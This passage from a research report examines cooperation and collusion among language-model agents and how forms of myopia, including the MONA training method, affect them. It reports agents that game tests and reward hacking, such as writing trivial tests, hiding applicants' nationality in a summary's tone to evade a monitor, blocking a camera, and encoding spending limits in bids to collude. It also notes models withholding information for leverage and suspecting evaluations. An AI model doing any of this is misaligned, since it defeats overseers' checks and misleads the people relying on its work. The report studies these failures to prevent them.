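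The agents' private notes support the claim that o3 was unwilling to cooperate. Yadav and colleagues searched the notes for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting one's own tasks first, and found them in 39% of o3's notes but in none of those from Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", though the game had no market and gave the agents no reason to bargain.

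The case against o3-mini is weaker. Such phrases appeared in only 0.1% of its notes, and it answered about 95% of requests in the original experiment. Its score fell from 50.4% to 17.2% when a program made the requests, which is odd if all the program did was remove a difficulty. The agents also submitted a smaller share of the tasks they were able to complete. They may have struggled with the number of automatic requests, which would be a failure of competence.

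The explicit protocol put the three steps of the best policy in the prompt. The bonus paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of the value of a task. Yadav and colleagues conclude that protocols help models that lack competence and bonuses help models that are unwilling. This fits o3, whose output nearly tripled with the bonus, though it still reached only about half the ceiling. It doesn't fit GPT-5-mini, which did well when a program handled the replies. Its main problem should therefore have been unwillingness, but it gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. The protocol also told agents to send what others asked for, so it may have changed their willingness as well as their competence.

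More patience would probably not have fixed these failures. The bonus worked by rewarding agents immediately, and the protocol worked by giving them instructions. Looking ahead may even have done harm in o3's case, because withholding information to trade it later makes sense only for an agent that expects later rounds. Extending the experiment to 30 rounds raised o3's result to only about a quarter of the ceiling.

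### Newer evidence on teams of agents

Yadav and colleagues tested models from 2025, and Sol's perfect score in Malenfant's game where helping required a greater sacrifice suggests that some newer models help more reliably. Other research from 2026 still finds large drops in performance when agents work together. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) cites an experiment by Khatua and colleagues in which pairs of coding agents performed 30% worse than agents working alone. The pairs sent vague messages, broke commitments and misjudged what their partners would do.

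Many of the losses come from poor handling of information, as team theory would suggest. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) took a problem that one agent could solve with all the information and split that information between two agents. The pairs did worse than the single agent. Some agents invented facts that neither had received, and others failed to ask their partner for facts they lacked. In *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), inaccurate information harmed teams most, followed by irrelevant information.

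Communication also uses resources that the agents could spend on the task. *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) let agents divide a fixed budget of tokens, the units of text that models read and write, between acting and learning from one another. The agents built on their peers' skills, but groups that managed their own learning did no better than independent agents with the same budget.

Training has so far brought only modest improvement, at least in small models. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), training reduced the share of conversations with coordination failures from 67.8% to 62.0%. Agents ignored their teammates' input less often, but they withheld information in about the same share of conversations (18.5% before training and 18.7% after).

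Teams can fail even when their members communicate well. *CollabSim* (2026) describes an investment game in which agents used their good understanding of one another to agree on a strategy that served individuals at the group's expense. In a separate trading game with ten agents, one stopped trading as the deadline approached and made five kinds of goods by itself, and the group gradually broke up into isolated producers.

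Whom each agent serves also matters. *Worse Together* (Paliskara and Namchittai, 2026) compared one agent serving several users with a team in which each agent served one user. It tested five frontier models in 77 scenarios, including shared calendars and computing budgets. The teams did worse in all four types of environment, and they failed completely in two of them when the agents couldn't communicate. Communication reduced the losses, but substantial gaps remained. Since the users had different goals, part of the gap may come from conflicts of interest, where deterrence could help, and part from the same information problems that agents with a shared goal have.

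## Why today's language models cooperate in social dilemmas

Making agents short-sighted removes only the cooperation that requires patience, so how much is lost depends on why the agents cooperate. An agent that lends computing capacity only to get a loan in return would stop, but one that lends because it cares about the borrower, or because training gave it a habit of agreeing to requests, may continue.

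In a single game, all three motives can produce the same behaviour, but they respond differently to changes. Cooperation based on calculation about the future should stop when nobody can reward or punish the agent later. Cooperation based on concern for the other party should continue without future rewards, but only while it still benefits that party. Cooperation based on a learned habit may depend on the wording of the prompt, even when nobody's payoffs have changed. The critical discount factor cannot predict what a habitual agent will do, because that agent isn't weighing payoffs.

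### Six models in four dilemmas

*CoopEval* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Two of its four games are a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game, and both have a threshold of 1/2 under grim trigger.

In the third, a trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a second player, who decides whether to share the returns. Only the second player is tempted to cheat. That player gets 20 by keeping everything, 10 by sharing, and 4 once trust breaks down, so the threshold is 5/8.

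The fourth is the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns that price minus 2. Two sellers who both name 5 earn 5 each, but either could earn 6 by naming 4. Undercutting by 1 also raises a seller's earnings when both name 4 or both name 3, so the only stage equilibrium is for both to name 2. Staying at 5 requires a δ of at least 1/4.

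When the models played a single round, the five newer ones almost always defected, with or without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game. Its cooperation probably had little to do with concern for others. In some cases GPT-4o identified that one action was always better for it, then chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable". Being unpredictable helps in rock-paper-scissors but only lowers a player's score here, so this looks like a strategy carried over from other games.

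Each model was prompted to maximise its own points, and a model that follows this instruction should defect in a single round. The newer models' defection therefore doesn't show that they lack concern for others.

*CoopEval* then added four arrangements that make cooperation an equilibrium: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. Under repetition, the same players had a 0.8 probability of meeting again after each round, and they saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round, and each player saw its new partner's recent record. In one version, the record also covered the partner's earlier partners.

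In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The second column of results comes from a simulation of selection, in which each model's share of the population grew or shrank over 1,000 steps according to how much it earned. The last column gives average points in a stag hunt, used as a coordination baseline.

| Arrangement | Four dilemmas | After selection | Stag hunt |
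|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 7% | 2% | 3.7 |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% | 4.8 |
| Reputation, simple record | 32% | – | 5.0 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | – | 4.9 |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% | 4.7 |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% | 4.3 |

The single-round results differ most between the dilemmas and the stag hunt. In the dilemmas, selection made a bad result worse because models that defected outcompeted those that cooperated. In the stag hunt, selection raised the average from 3.7 to 5 without any added arrangement. Hunting stag together has a patience threshold of zero, so a model earns more by hunting stag when enough others do. The starting average of 3.7 is further evidence that models can miss an outcome that needs no patience. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o in particular often failed to choose stag.

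Reputation worked badly in the dilemmas partly because the models punished defection but did not reward cooperation. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with newcomers with no record, so a good reputation was worth less than it is in the theory.

The models' stated reasons suggest calculation. *CoopEval* used GPT-5.2 to classify these reasons, and the most common under every arrangement were the model's own payoff and equilibrium play. Reciprocity appeared occasionally under repetition and never under reputation.

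### How contracts and mediators replace patience

A mediator is an outside party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everybody knows in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for the one who delegates if the other does not. If the other player delegates, delegating too brings 3 and staying out brings at most 1. The best payoff from deviating was 5 without the mediator, so δ*, the patience needed for cooperation, falls from 1/2 to 0. Players need no patience because the response to a deviation comes in the same round, as with an automatic fine.

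Contracts do the same thing with payments. Suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who cooperates collects 3 from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each still gets 3. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 + 3 = 3 and the defector keeps 5 − 3 = 2. If both defect, each gets 1. A player therefore gets 3 by cooperating, whatever the other does, and 2 or 1 by defecting, so even an agent with δ = 0 and no trust in its partner should cooperate.

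Contracts and mediators don't require patience, but they do require someone who will reliably enforce the payments or carry out the plan. An unenforced promise isn't enough, because players would still do better by defecting. The players also have to adopt the contract or mediator. If everyone expects the others to refuse, universal defection is still an equilibrium, so these arrangements turn the social dilemma into a coordination problem.

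The models in *CoopEval* handled this problem fairly well. Each proposed a contract or a mediator, and the group then voted on the proposals. Cooperating was at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did, under 81% of the contracts proposed in the prisoner's dilemma and 94% of those proposed in the public goods game. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. Mediation was less effective because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not consistently delegate, even to the winning mediator.

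Contracts can also move payoffs between players. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Claude's result varied widely between runs, but *CoopEval* describes the model as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. An arrangement that removes the need for patience may still let others exploit a generous agent.

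### Whether models respond to the value of the future

If models cooperate in repeated games because they calculate, a more valuable future should make them cooperate more. The evidence on this seems to conflict.

*CoopEval* set the chance of another round in its prisoner's dilemma at 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. The average payoffs imply that models that kept the same partner cooperated 86%, 77% and 84% of the time, with no clear trend. With changing partners and the simple record, cooperation fell from 54% to 41% to 32% as another round became more likely.

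In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, by contrast, most models gave more often at higher discount factors (δ). Agents were paired at random. One decided whether to pay 1 to give the other 5, and the recipient then sent a public message about the decision. No pair met twice, so a giver could be rewarded only through gossip. Giving is worthwhile for a self-interested agent if δ is at least 1/5. The table shows how often each model gave.

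| Model | No gossip, δ = 0.99 | Gossip, δ = 0.1 | Gossip, δ = 0.5 | Gossip, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 50% | 62% | 60% |
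| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Much as deterrence theory predicts, the first two models give when gossip can reward them and the future matters enough, and almost never otherwise. GPT-4o mini gives at every discount factor, even below the threshold. In a related game where everyone knew in advance which round was the last, it still cooperated 84% of the time, while the four reasoning models never exceeded 5%. Short-sightedness would probably change o4-mini's behaviour a great deal and GPT-4o mini's very little.

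Much of the apparent conflict comes from the different ranges of values tested. All three chances in *CoopEval* are above its threshold of 1/2, so cooperating with the same partner is an equilibrium at all of them. The discount factors in the gossip experiment start at 0.1, below its threshold of 1/5, and several models' behavior changed most between 0.1 and 0.5. The two results are therefore compatible if models respond to whether cooperation is worthwhile at all but less to how worthwhile it is.

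The prompts also differed. *CoopEval* told models how likely another round was, and the gossip experiment gave them a discount factor for later rewards. The two are mathematically equivalent, but a model may respond more strongly to one than the other. In the main gossip experiments, the agents also received information about the game's equilibria. When *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* left this information out, o4-mini and DeepSeek with reasoning still always gave in the donation game at δ = 0.99. That check doesn't show whether they would have stopped giving at δ = 0.1 without the information.

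Neither difference explains why reputation worked *better* when the future was less likely. The scoring may be one cause, because *CoopEval* runs a fixed number of rounds and gives later rounds less weight when the chance of reaching them is lower. The first three rounds make up about two thirds of the score when the chance of continuing is 0.7, but around 30% when it is 0.9. Since the models were more cooperative towards partners with no record, a lower chance of continuing could raise the score even if the models behaved identically. Random variation may also have contributed. The Gemini version without reasoning went from 76% at 0.7 to 13% at 0.8 and 32% at 0.9, with only three repetitions of each setting.

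Older models also respond weakly to the chance of future rounds. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) gave six of them, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the repeated prisoner's dilemma that Dal Bó had given to people. People's cooperation rose from 9% when there was no chance of another round to 38% when the chance was 75%. The models also cooperated more when another round was possible, but Zheng and colleagues found them less sensitive than people to changes in the game.

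### Whether a longer memory helps

Calculation about the future also requires some memory of the past, because an agent can't punish a defection it has no record of. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a longer record supports more cooperation, using seven open-weight models in the same four kinds of dilemma. Copies of one model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 0.99 chance of continuing after each, and saw between 0 and 80 past rounds. The researchers prompted them to maximise their long-term reward.

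Most models defected when they saw no record of past rounds, and a record of two rounds sharply increased cooperation. But in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation then declined as the record grew longer. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of rounds when it saw two past rounds and in 21% when it saw 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more at every record length.

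The chance of continuing was the same throughout, so a less valuable future does not explain the decline. Liu and colleagues suggest that one stray defection provokes retaliation, which stays in the record for many rounds and makes the models less forgiving. When they replaced the record with an equally long invented history of cooperation, cooperation recovered substantially, so the length of the prompt alone did not cause the decline.

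Thinking about the future seemed to protect cooperation. In the combinations that stayed cooperative, the models used more forward-looking language in their written reasoning. Liu and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 past rounds visible, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points depending on the game, including in three games that were not in the training examples. This suggests that forward-looking reasoning supports cooperation, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so the training may have just taught the model to cooperate.

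Reasoning did not always help, however. When the models answered without reasoning step by step, cooperation often declined less as the record of past play grew. Perhaps reasoning about future benefits helps cooperation but reasoning about past defections harms it. If so, training that discourages thought about the future could leave agents with only the harmful kind of reasoning.

The test for collusion in electricity markets is to shorten agents' memory and see whether prices fall. These results also complicate that test. If pricing agents behaved like the models here, cutting their record from 80 rounds to two might strengthen their collusion, and only removing the record altogether would be likely to end it.

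### Generosity in private and in public

An experimenter can separate calculation from other motives by changing whether anyone will find out what an agent did. Perrault and Wilder (2026) did this in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, using a simulated world where agents earn credits by completing tasks and pay 10 credits of upkeep each round. An agent whose balance falls below zero shuts down permanently. Each round, a model chooses between packages that set the tasks and earnings of both itself and another agent. In one example, it can earn the one credit it needs to survive, or earn nothing and shut down while the other agent receives 100.

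In the baseline condition, the other agent never learns what the model chose. In the public condition, future partners can see the model's past choices. Publicity makes generosity more useful to the giver without changing who the recipient is or what they need. If a model gives more in public, at least part of its generosity probably comes from calculation.

GPT-5.6 Sol gave more in public. It placed a higher value on the other agent's credits and more often accepted tasks it liked less so the other agent could have better ones, but it was no more willing to shut itself down for the other's benefit. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 also gave more in public, especially to agents unlike itself, though it placed some value on preventing another agent's shutdown in both conditions.

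Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly everyone, and publicity made little difference. It valued a credit for another agent as much as one for itself and would shut down to keep the other running. An agent with those values has a patience threshold of zero in the prisoner's dilemma used here. The main exception was an agent that spent its spare credits on video games. Fable was more willing to let that agent shut down.

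Perrault and Wilder warn that changes in framing can dramatically change what current models do, so these results may not carry over to other settings. In their own experiment, they described the other agent as either the model's "continuation" or its "fork" and kept the rest of the wording identical. Sol often agreed to shut down so that a continuation would get 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a fork. They interpret this as concern that depends on how close the other agent seems. It could also be a learned response to the word used, since only the description of the other agent had changed.

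In a third condition, the models were told that they were in an evaluation that would run many times, and that success meant a high average number of credits. Sol and GLM became much less generous. Fable favoured its own copies over other agents, which raises the average if the copies do the same. So the prompt could change even Fable's generosity, although publicity barely affected it.

The models may also have been generous because they suspected a test. In a sample of baseline responses, 19% of GLM's and 4% of Fable's mentioned that possibility. Perrault and Wilder treat such figures as a minimum, because even models that had been told about the evaluation often didn't mention it.

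Models' accounts of their motives are incomplete evidence in other ways too. Several of the changes in Sol's behaviour hardly appeared in the summaries of its reasoning. The self-interested reasons models gave in *CoopEval* may therefore leave out habit or concern for others, especially since the models were prompted to be self-interested.

### Whether generosity would survive short-sightedness

Fable's behaviour suggests that some cooperation would continue without patience. If a model gives the same amount whether or not anyone can reward it later, making it ignore later rewards should change little. The same applies to GPT-4o mini, whether it acts from concern or habit. This inference assumes that developers could shorten an agent's horizon without changing its other dispositions. None of these experiments tested that assumption, because they changed the prompt or the game, as Kang's experiment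 did, rather than the training.

Generous agents may also not last. If people choose whichever agent earns them the most, agents that help at their own expense may be replaced by agents that don't. When *CoopEval* simulated this kind of selection, GPT-4o almost disappeared from the single-round dilemmas, and the remaining models earned even less than the original mixture had.

Defectors always have the advantage in a single round, but repetition can reverse this. Suppose agents are paired at random for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.9. Some always defect, and the rest, the cooperators, play grim trigger. Two cooperators earn 30 each over the relationship. A cooperator paired with a defector earns 9, and the defector earns 14. Two defectors earn 10 each. The cooperators do better on average once they make up more than 1/17 (about 6%) of the population. This is consistent with the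 simulation, where selection raised cooperation under repetition from 59% to 99%.

The cooperators in this example need a habit of retaliating, but they don't need to care about the future themselves. Selection can favour the habit because the people choosing the agents add up the payoffs over the whole relationship. A short-sighted agent that happens to reciprocate could therefore do well as long as it keeps meeting the same partners. Hiding agents' identities or shuffling them between groups would remove this protection. So would training that rewards only the immediate payoff, because it would favour defection in each round.

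The pressure may be weaker in practice than in the simulation. People also choose agents for their price and reliability, and most of an agent's work isn't a social dilemma. A principal with many agents gains when they are generous to one another, so it has reason to preserve that generosity. Generosity between agents of rival principals is harder to sustain when it leaves the generous agent's principal worse off. Contracts would protect that generosity better than patience does, because they would leave agents little to gain from defecting even in a single round.

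## What different forms of myopia take away

A requirement that agents be myopic can mean at least four different things, and each removes different kinds of cooperation.

An agent with the strictest form of myopia gives no weight to later reward (δ = 0 in the earlier calculations). This myopia rules out the loans and the manual but not following precedent.

In a second form of myopia, each training update depends only on the reward for the current step. This gives the agent no reason to become far-sighted, but it doesn't determine what the agent ends up caring about. A language model, for example, may have learned from human writing to return favours before this training began.

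Developers can also divide an agent's work into episodes and erase its memory after each one. They can make the agent as patient as they like within an episode, but once the episode ends, the agent cannot punish a partner for cheating because it doesn't remember the cheating. A partner that keeps records could still retaliate against the agent, but that threat deters the agent only if it knows about the records and cares about later episodes. Ordinary training gives it no reason to care, since reward usually counts only within an episode.

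Finally, developers can limit how far ahead the agent plans. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that looks only N steps ahead but keeps acting indefinitely, replanning at every step. It never invests in new capabilities that pay off only after N steps, which makes it easier for people to foresee where its actions might lead. Mistakes in its reward function about the far future also do no immediate harm. Holtman adds that humans could exploit the agent's short horizon if they ever had to fight it. A rival's agent could presumably do the same, by offering it a small gain now that leads to a large loss after N steps.

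Deterrence can still work on an agent with a planning limit. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma considers only this round and the next, weights them equally, and expects its partner to play grim trigger. Defecting now brings 5 and then 1, a total of 6. Cooperating now and defecting in the next round brings 3 and then 5, a total of 8. The agent therefore cooperates, intending to defect next time. When the next round arrives, it plans again and reaches the same result, so it keeps postponing defection and cooperates forever.

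The size of the temptation makes no difference here. In the notation used for the critical discount factor, cooperating now and cheating later is worth v + d, while cheating now and being punished later is worth d + p. Since d appears in both, the agent cooperates whenever punishment is worse than cooperation. This requires the agent to predict the retaliation. Holtman's agent learns from a record of what it has observed, so it would probably learn to expect retaliation from a partner that had retaliated before.

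| Requirement | Deterrence | Foresight | Memory of past rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight on later reward | Lost | Lost, unless someone rewards the work today | Kept |
| Training updates that ignore later outcomes | Not learned from later reward, but an overseer's approval can restore it | Not learned from later reward, but approval can restore it | Kept |
| Episodes that end with memory erased | Kept within an episode, though a known last round can undo it; mostly lost between episodes | Kept within an episode | Lost between episodes, unless a log survives |
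| Planning limit of N rounds | Kept if retaliation comes within N rounds | Kept for benefits that arrive within N rounds | Kept |

### How MONA works

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) is a training method of the second kind. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues introduced it in *MONA* in January 2025 to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its developers would not want. They were concerned with hacks that take several steps, where an early step sets up a later one and neither would be enough alone.

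The method trains the agent as follows:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. The environment gives it any reward that this step earns by itself.
3. An overseer, which can be a person or another model, judges how useful the action looks for the rest of the task and adds this judgement as a second reward, called approval. The overseer doesn't wait to see what the action leads to.
4. The training update makes the action more or less likely according to the sum of these two rewards. Rewards from later steps have no effect on it.

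Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows, so an agent can learn an early action that makes no sense to observers but leads to reward later. Under MONA, the same action earns only its immediate reward and whatever approval the overseer gives it. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but it relies on the overseer's foresight to do so.

### What the experiments found

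Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but did not check how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of tests. Each method had ten training runs.

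In another setting, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained agent did better than cash flow alone would allow, yet its average penalty from the monitor was below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent did about as well as an agent can without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

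The last setting was a small grid with two boxes, in which the agent should push only one into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. With ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7%. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

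Approval in that comparison came from an ideal judge, which the researchers had calculated from a policy already known to behave well. Heath replaced it with one that had to learn from examples. In the best run the agent still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The trials were small, mostly with one run per setting and at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath also points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The result is therefore weak evidence that MONA remains safe with an imperfect overseer, but it suggests that the agent's usefulness depends heavily on the overseer's quality.

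### The cost of MONA and its lack of guarantees

MONA agents will almost always score lower on the measured reward than agents with ordinary training, because ordinary training maximises that reward directly. The loss matters most when good plans are hard to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts and later proved brilliant. An overseer who thought the move was a blunder would not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and proposed it for much more capable ones.

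A good enough overseer can eliminate the loss. If approval equals the true value of continuing with the best possible policy, MONA provably finds that policy. If approval instead reflects the value of continuing as some expert would, MONA does at least as well as that expert.

The MONA paper also states that the method does not guarantee safety, even with perfect optimisation. An agent might take the first step of a hack because that step happens to look good by itself, and then be able to complete the hack. According to the paper, this is much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks.

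A longer horizon does not always bring more reward. In one example, an agent that optimises one step at a time gets a total reward of 91, while one that optimises two steps gets −91, because the path that looks better over two steps leads to a large loss on the third.

### What an overseer's approval restores

An overseer's approval can restore the foresight needed for a joint task with a delayed benefit, such as writing the manual, which lowers each agent's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 3 in the next round. An agent trained only on each step's reward would count just the loss of 1. An overseer who foresees the benefit and gives the next round a weight of 0.9 adds 2.7 in approval, so writing the manual earns a net reward of 1.7. The overseer doesn't need to be accurate, since any approval above 1 outweighs the loss. But if the overseer doesn't see why the manual would be useful, the agent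 won't write it, so MONA discourages useful work whose value only the agent can see.

Overseer approval can restore deterrence by the same arithmetic. Suppose the agent plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a partner that uses grim trigger, and the overseer again gives the next round a weight of 0.9. The future is worth 27 after cooperating and 9 after defecting. If the overseer adds these amounts to the current payoffs as approval, cooperating earns 30 and defecting 14, the same totals as for a patient agent with δ = 0.9. An overseer who judges actions by their long-run value to the principal would therefore teach the agent to lend computing capacity, but would also teach a seller's agent not to undercut a rival.

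A myopic agent often doesn't need approval to retaliate. If it expects its partner to defect, it will defect too, because defecting gets it 1 instead of 0. It does need approval to stop retaliating, since defecting still gives it a higher payoff in the current round even when its partner is ready to cooperate again. It also needs approval for punishments that hurt the punisher. The helper in Kang's Samaritan's dilemma gives up 1 in the current round by withholding help, so the overseer would have to value withholding at least 1 more than helping.

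An overseer could try to restore foresight without deterrence by crediting only the benefits that would arrive even if nobody treated the agent differently afterwards. The manual would pass this test, but the loan would fail, and so would hunting stag alone to persuade a partner to join in, although that threatens nobody. The rule would also be hard to follow, because an overseer who asks whether an action will help the company may count a partner's goodwill without noticing.

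Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar problem with overseers who delegate judgement to a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary and bet on a high score, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why. A market that forecast a seller's profits could reward tacit collusion in the same way. MONA is designed for cases where overseers can't follow an agent's plans, so it offers little protection when the overseer's own principal profits from the collusion.

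The only direct test was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues had two agents compete in a series of auctions. Each agent had a spending limit, and each had the higher limit half the time. They could have colluded by letting the one with the higher limit win for a penny. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce this collusion and MONA to prevent it. With ordinary training, some agents did try colluding by telling each other their limits, and others by hiding the information in their opening bids, which were 0.0001 for an above-average limit and 0.01 for a below-average one. Their rewards rose briefly, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as the MONA agents did. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training two agents at once over long episodes. Since ordinary training did not produce lasting collusion, the experiment can't show whether MONA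 would prevent it.

### Horizons in rounds and in hours

A developer might describe an agent's horizon in hours, but deterrence depends on the discount factor per round. Suppose the agent discounts exponentially with a time constant of one hour. A payoff t hours away then has a weight of e^(−t), which is about 0.37 at one hour and 0.14 at two. The table converts this hourly discounting into a discount factor per round.

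| One interaction every | δ per round |
|---|---|
| Second | 0.9997 |
| Minute | 0.98 |
| Ten minutes | 0.85 |
| Hour | 0.37 |
| Day | 0.00000000004 |

The same agent is extremely patient with a partner it deals with every second and has almost no patience with one it deals with daily. In the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation requires a δ of at least 1/2, it can sustain cooperation with any partner it meets at least once every 42 minutes or so.

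Foresight depends instead on how long the benefit takes to arrive. This agent will do work that lowers its payoff by 1 now and raises it by 3 later only if the benefit arrives within about 66 minutes. It would not write documentation that won't be useful until next week, but it could collude on prices that change every second. Limiting an agent's horizon in hours can therefore remove useful foresight while leaving harmful deterrence almost unchanged.

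Shortening the horizon further makes this worse before it makes it better. For agents that interact every second, δ falls below 1/2 only if the time constant is less than about 1.4 seconds. Such an agent would refuse to lose 1 now to gain 3 two seconds later.

A training step can also contain several rounds of interaction, and then the agent still has a reason to fear retaliation within that step. In the auction experiment, Farquhar and colleagues treated a whole auction as one step, although it could contain many bids and messages. They advise making steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate, but a step that is easy to evaluate could still contain a threat and the response to it.

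### Cooperation before a known last round

Fixed-length episodes have a known last round, so cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma unravels backward from that round. This may be another reason collusion did not last in the auctions, if the agents could tell which auction was last.

The unravelling argument depends on the stage game having only one equilibrium. If it has several, the players can base their last-round choice among them on what happened earlier. Suppose two agents meet for exactly two rounds. In each round they play the usual prisoner's dilemma by deciding whether to lend computing capacity, and simultaneously each chooses a data format. Each gets an extra 4 if both choose the new format, an extra 1 if both choose the old one, and nothing extra if their choices differ.

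In the last round neither agent will lend, but either format is stable. With no loans, each agent gets 1 + 4 = 5 if they use the new format and 1 + 1 = 2 if they use the old one. So they can agree to lend and use the new format in the first round, then use it again only if both lent.

An agent that keeps to this agreement gets 3 + 4 = 7 in the first round and 5 in the second, a total of 12. An agent that borrows without lending gets 5 + 4 = 9 and then 2, a total of 11. Keeping to the agreement is better if both rounds count equally, and stays better as long as δ is at least 2/3. In an episode of ten rounds, the same threat would protect the loans in the first nine.

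Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved a general version of this result in *Finitely Repeated Games*. If each player does better in some equilibria of the stage game than in others, patient players in a long enough game can sustain almost everything the folk theorem allows. Games with three or more players also need a further condition on the payoffs. Agents that work together often share a convention they could threaten to abandon, so ending episodes at a known time may not remove deterrence.

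The threat may fail if the agents can talk after the first round. The agent that was cheated would also lose 3 by returning to the old format, so both would prefer to overlook the cheating. An agent that expects this has no reason to lend.

### How agents can turn out less myopic than intended

Training for myopia may fail to produce a myopic agent. If it does fail, more of the useful cooperation would survive than the table above implies, but so would more of the collusion. The evidence for the possible causes of this failure varies a great deal.

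Farquhar and colleagues directly demonstrated one cause, approval that depends on outcomes. In the loan task, they had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the result as approval for the summary. Each update still covered only one step, but the agent again learned to convey nationality through tone because the frozen model responded to it. Overseers will be tempted to check results this way because it makes their judgements more accurate, but the more they do so, the closer MONA comes to ordinary reinforcement learning.

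Another cause is selection among trained agents. Suppose developers train many agents myopically but periodically replace the worst performers with copies of the best. The myopic updates may penalize an agent that gives up reward now for more later, but the competition may favor it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that, in simple environments, adding such a competition sometimes made supposedly myopic learners act for later benefit, and that some Q-learning programs did so without any competition. Developers who adjust their training settings to improve long-run results apply a weaker form of the same pressure, though it is unclear whether it is strong enough to matter.

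Agents may also keep far-sighted habits from earlier training. Language models learn to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs, so short-sighted training can produce behaviour that makes sense over a longer period. GPT-4o mini's gifts at a discount factor of 0.1 may be a habit of this kind. But myopic training can remove some habits. Farquhar and colleagues started with a grid agent that always blocked the camera, and training it with MONA stopped this. Habits that never come up during myopic training would probably survive.

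Rewards beyond a horizon of several steps can also influence an agent's current behaviour. Those rewards affect how the agent will act in the last steps of its window, and it takes those actions into account now. Farquhar and colleagues say the consequences are hard to predict but probably milder than those of optimising for the whole future.

Only arguments support the remaining causes. Richard Ngo (2020), in *Arguments against myopic training*, suggests that an agent may learn to reproduce its overseer's foresight. If the overseer approves of software features that will attract users next year, the agent may earn the most approval by forecasting which features will do so and choosing those. It would then be planning for the long term even though every training update was myopic. This would do no harm if the agent wanted only the approval, but if it came to want the users, it might pursue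 them in ways the overseer had not approved.

Xu and Hubinger describe another case, an agent that doesn't press the button because its predecessors think the way it does. Myopic training should discourage this reasoning whenever it lowers immediate reward, but it can't correct an agent that starts reasoning this way after training ends.

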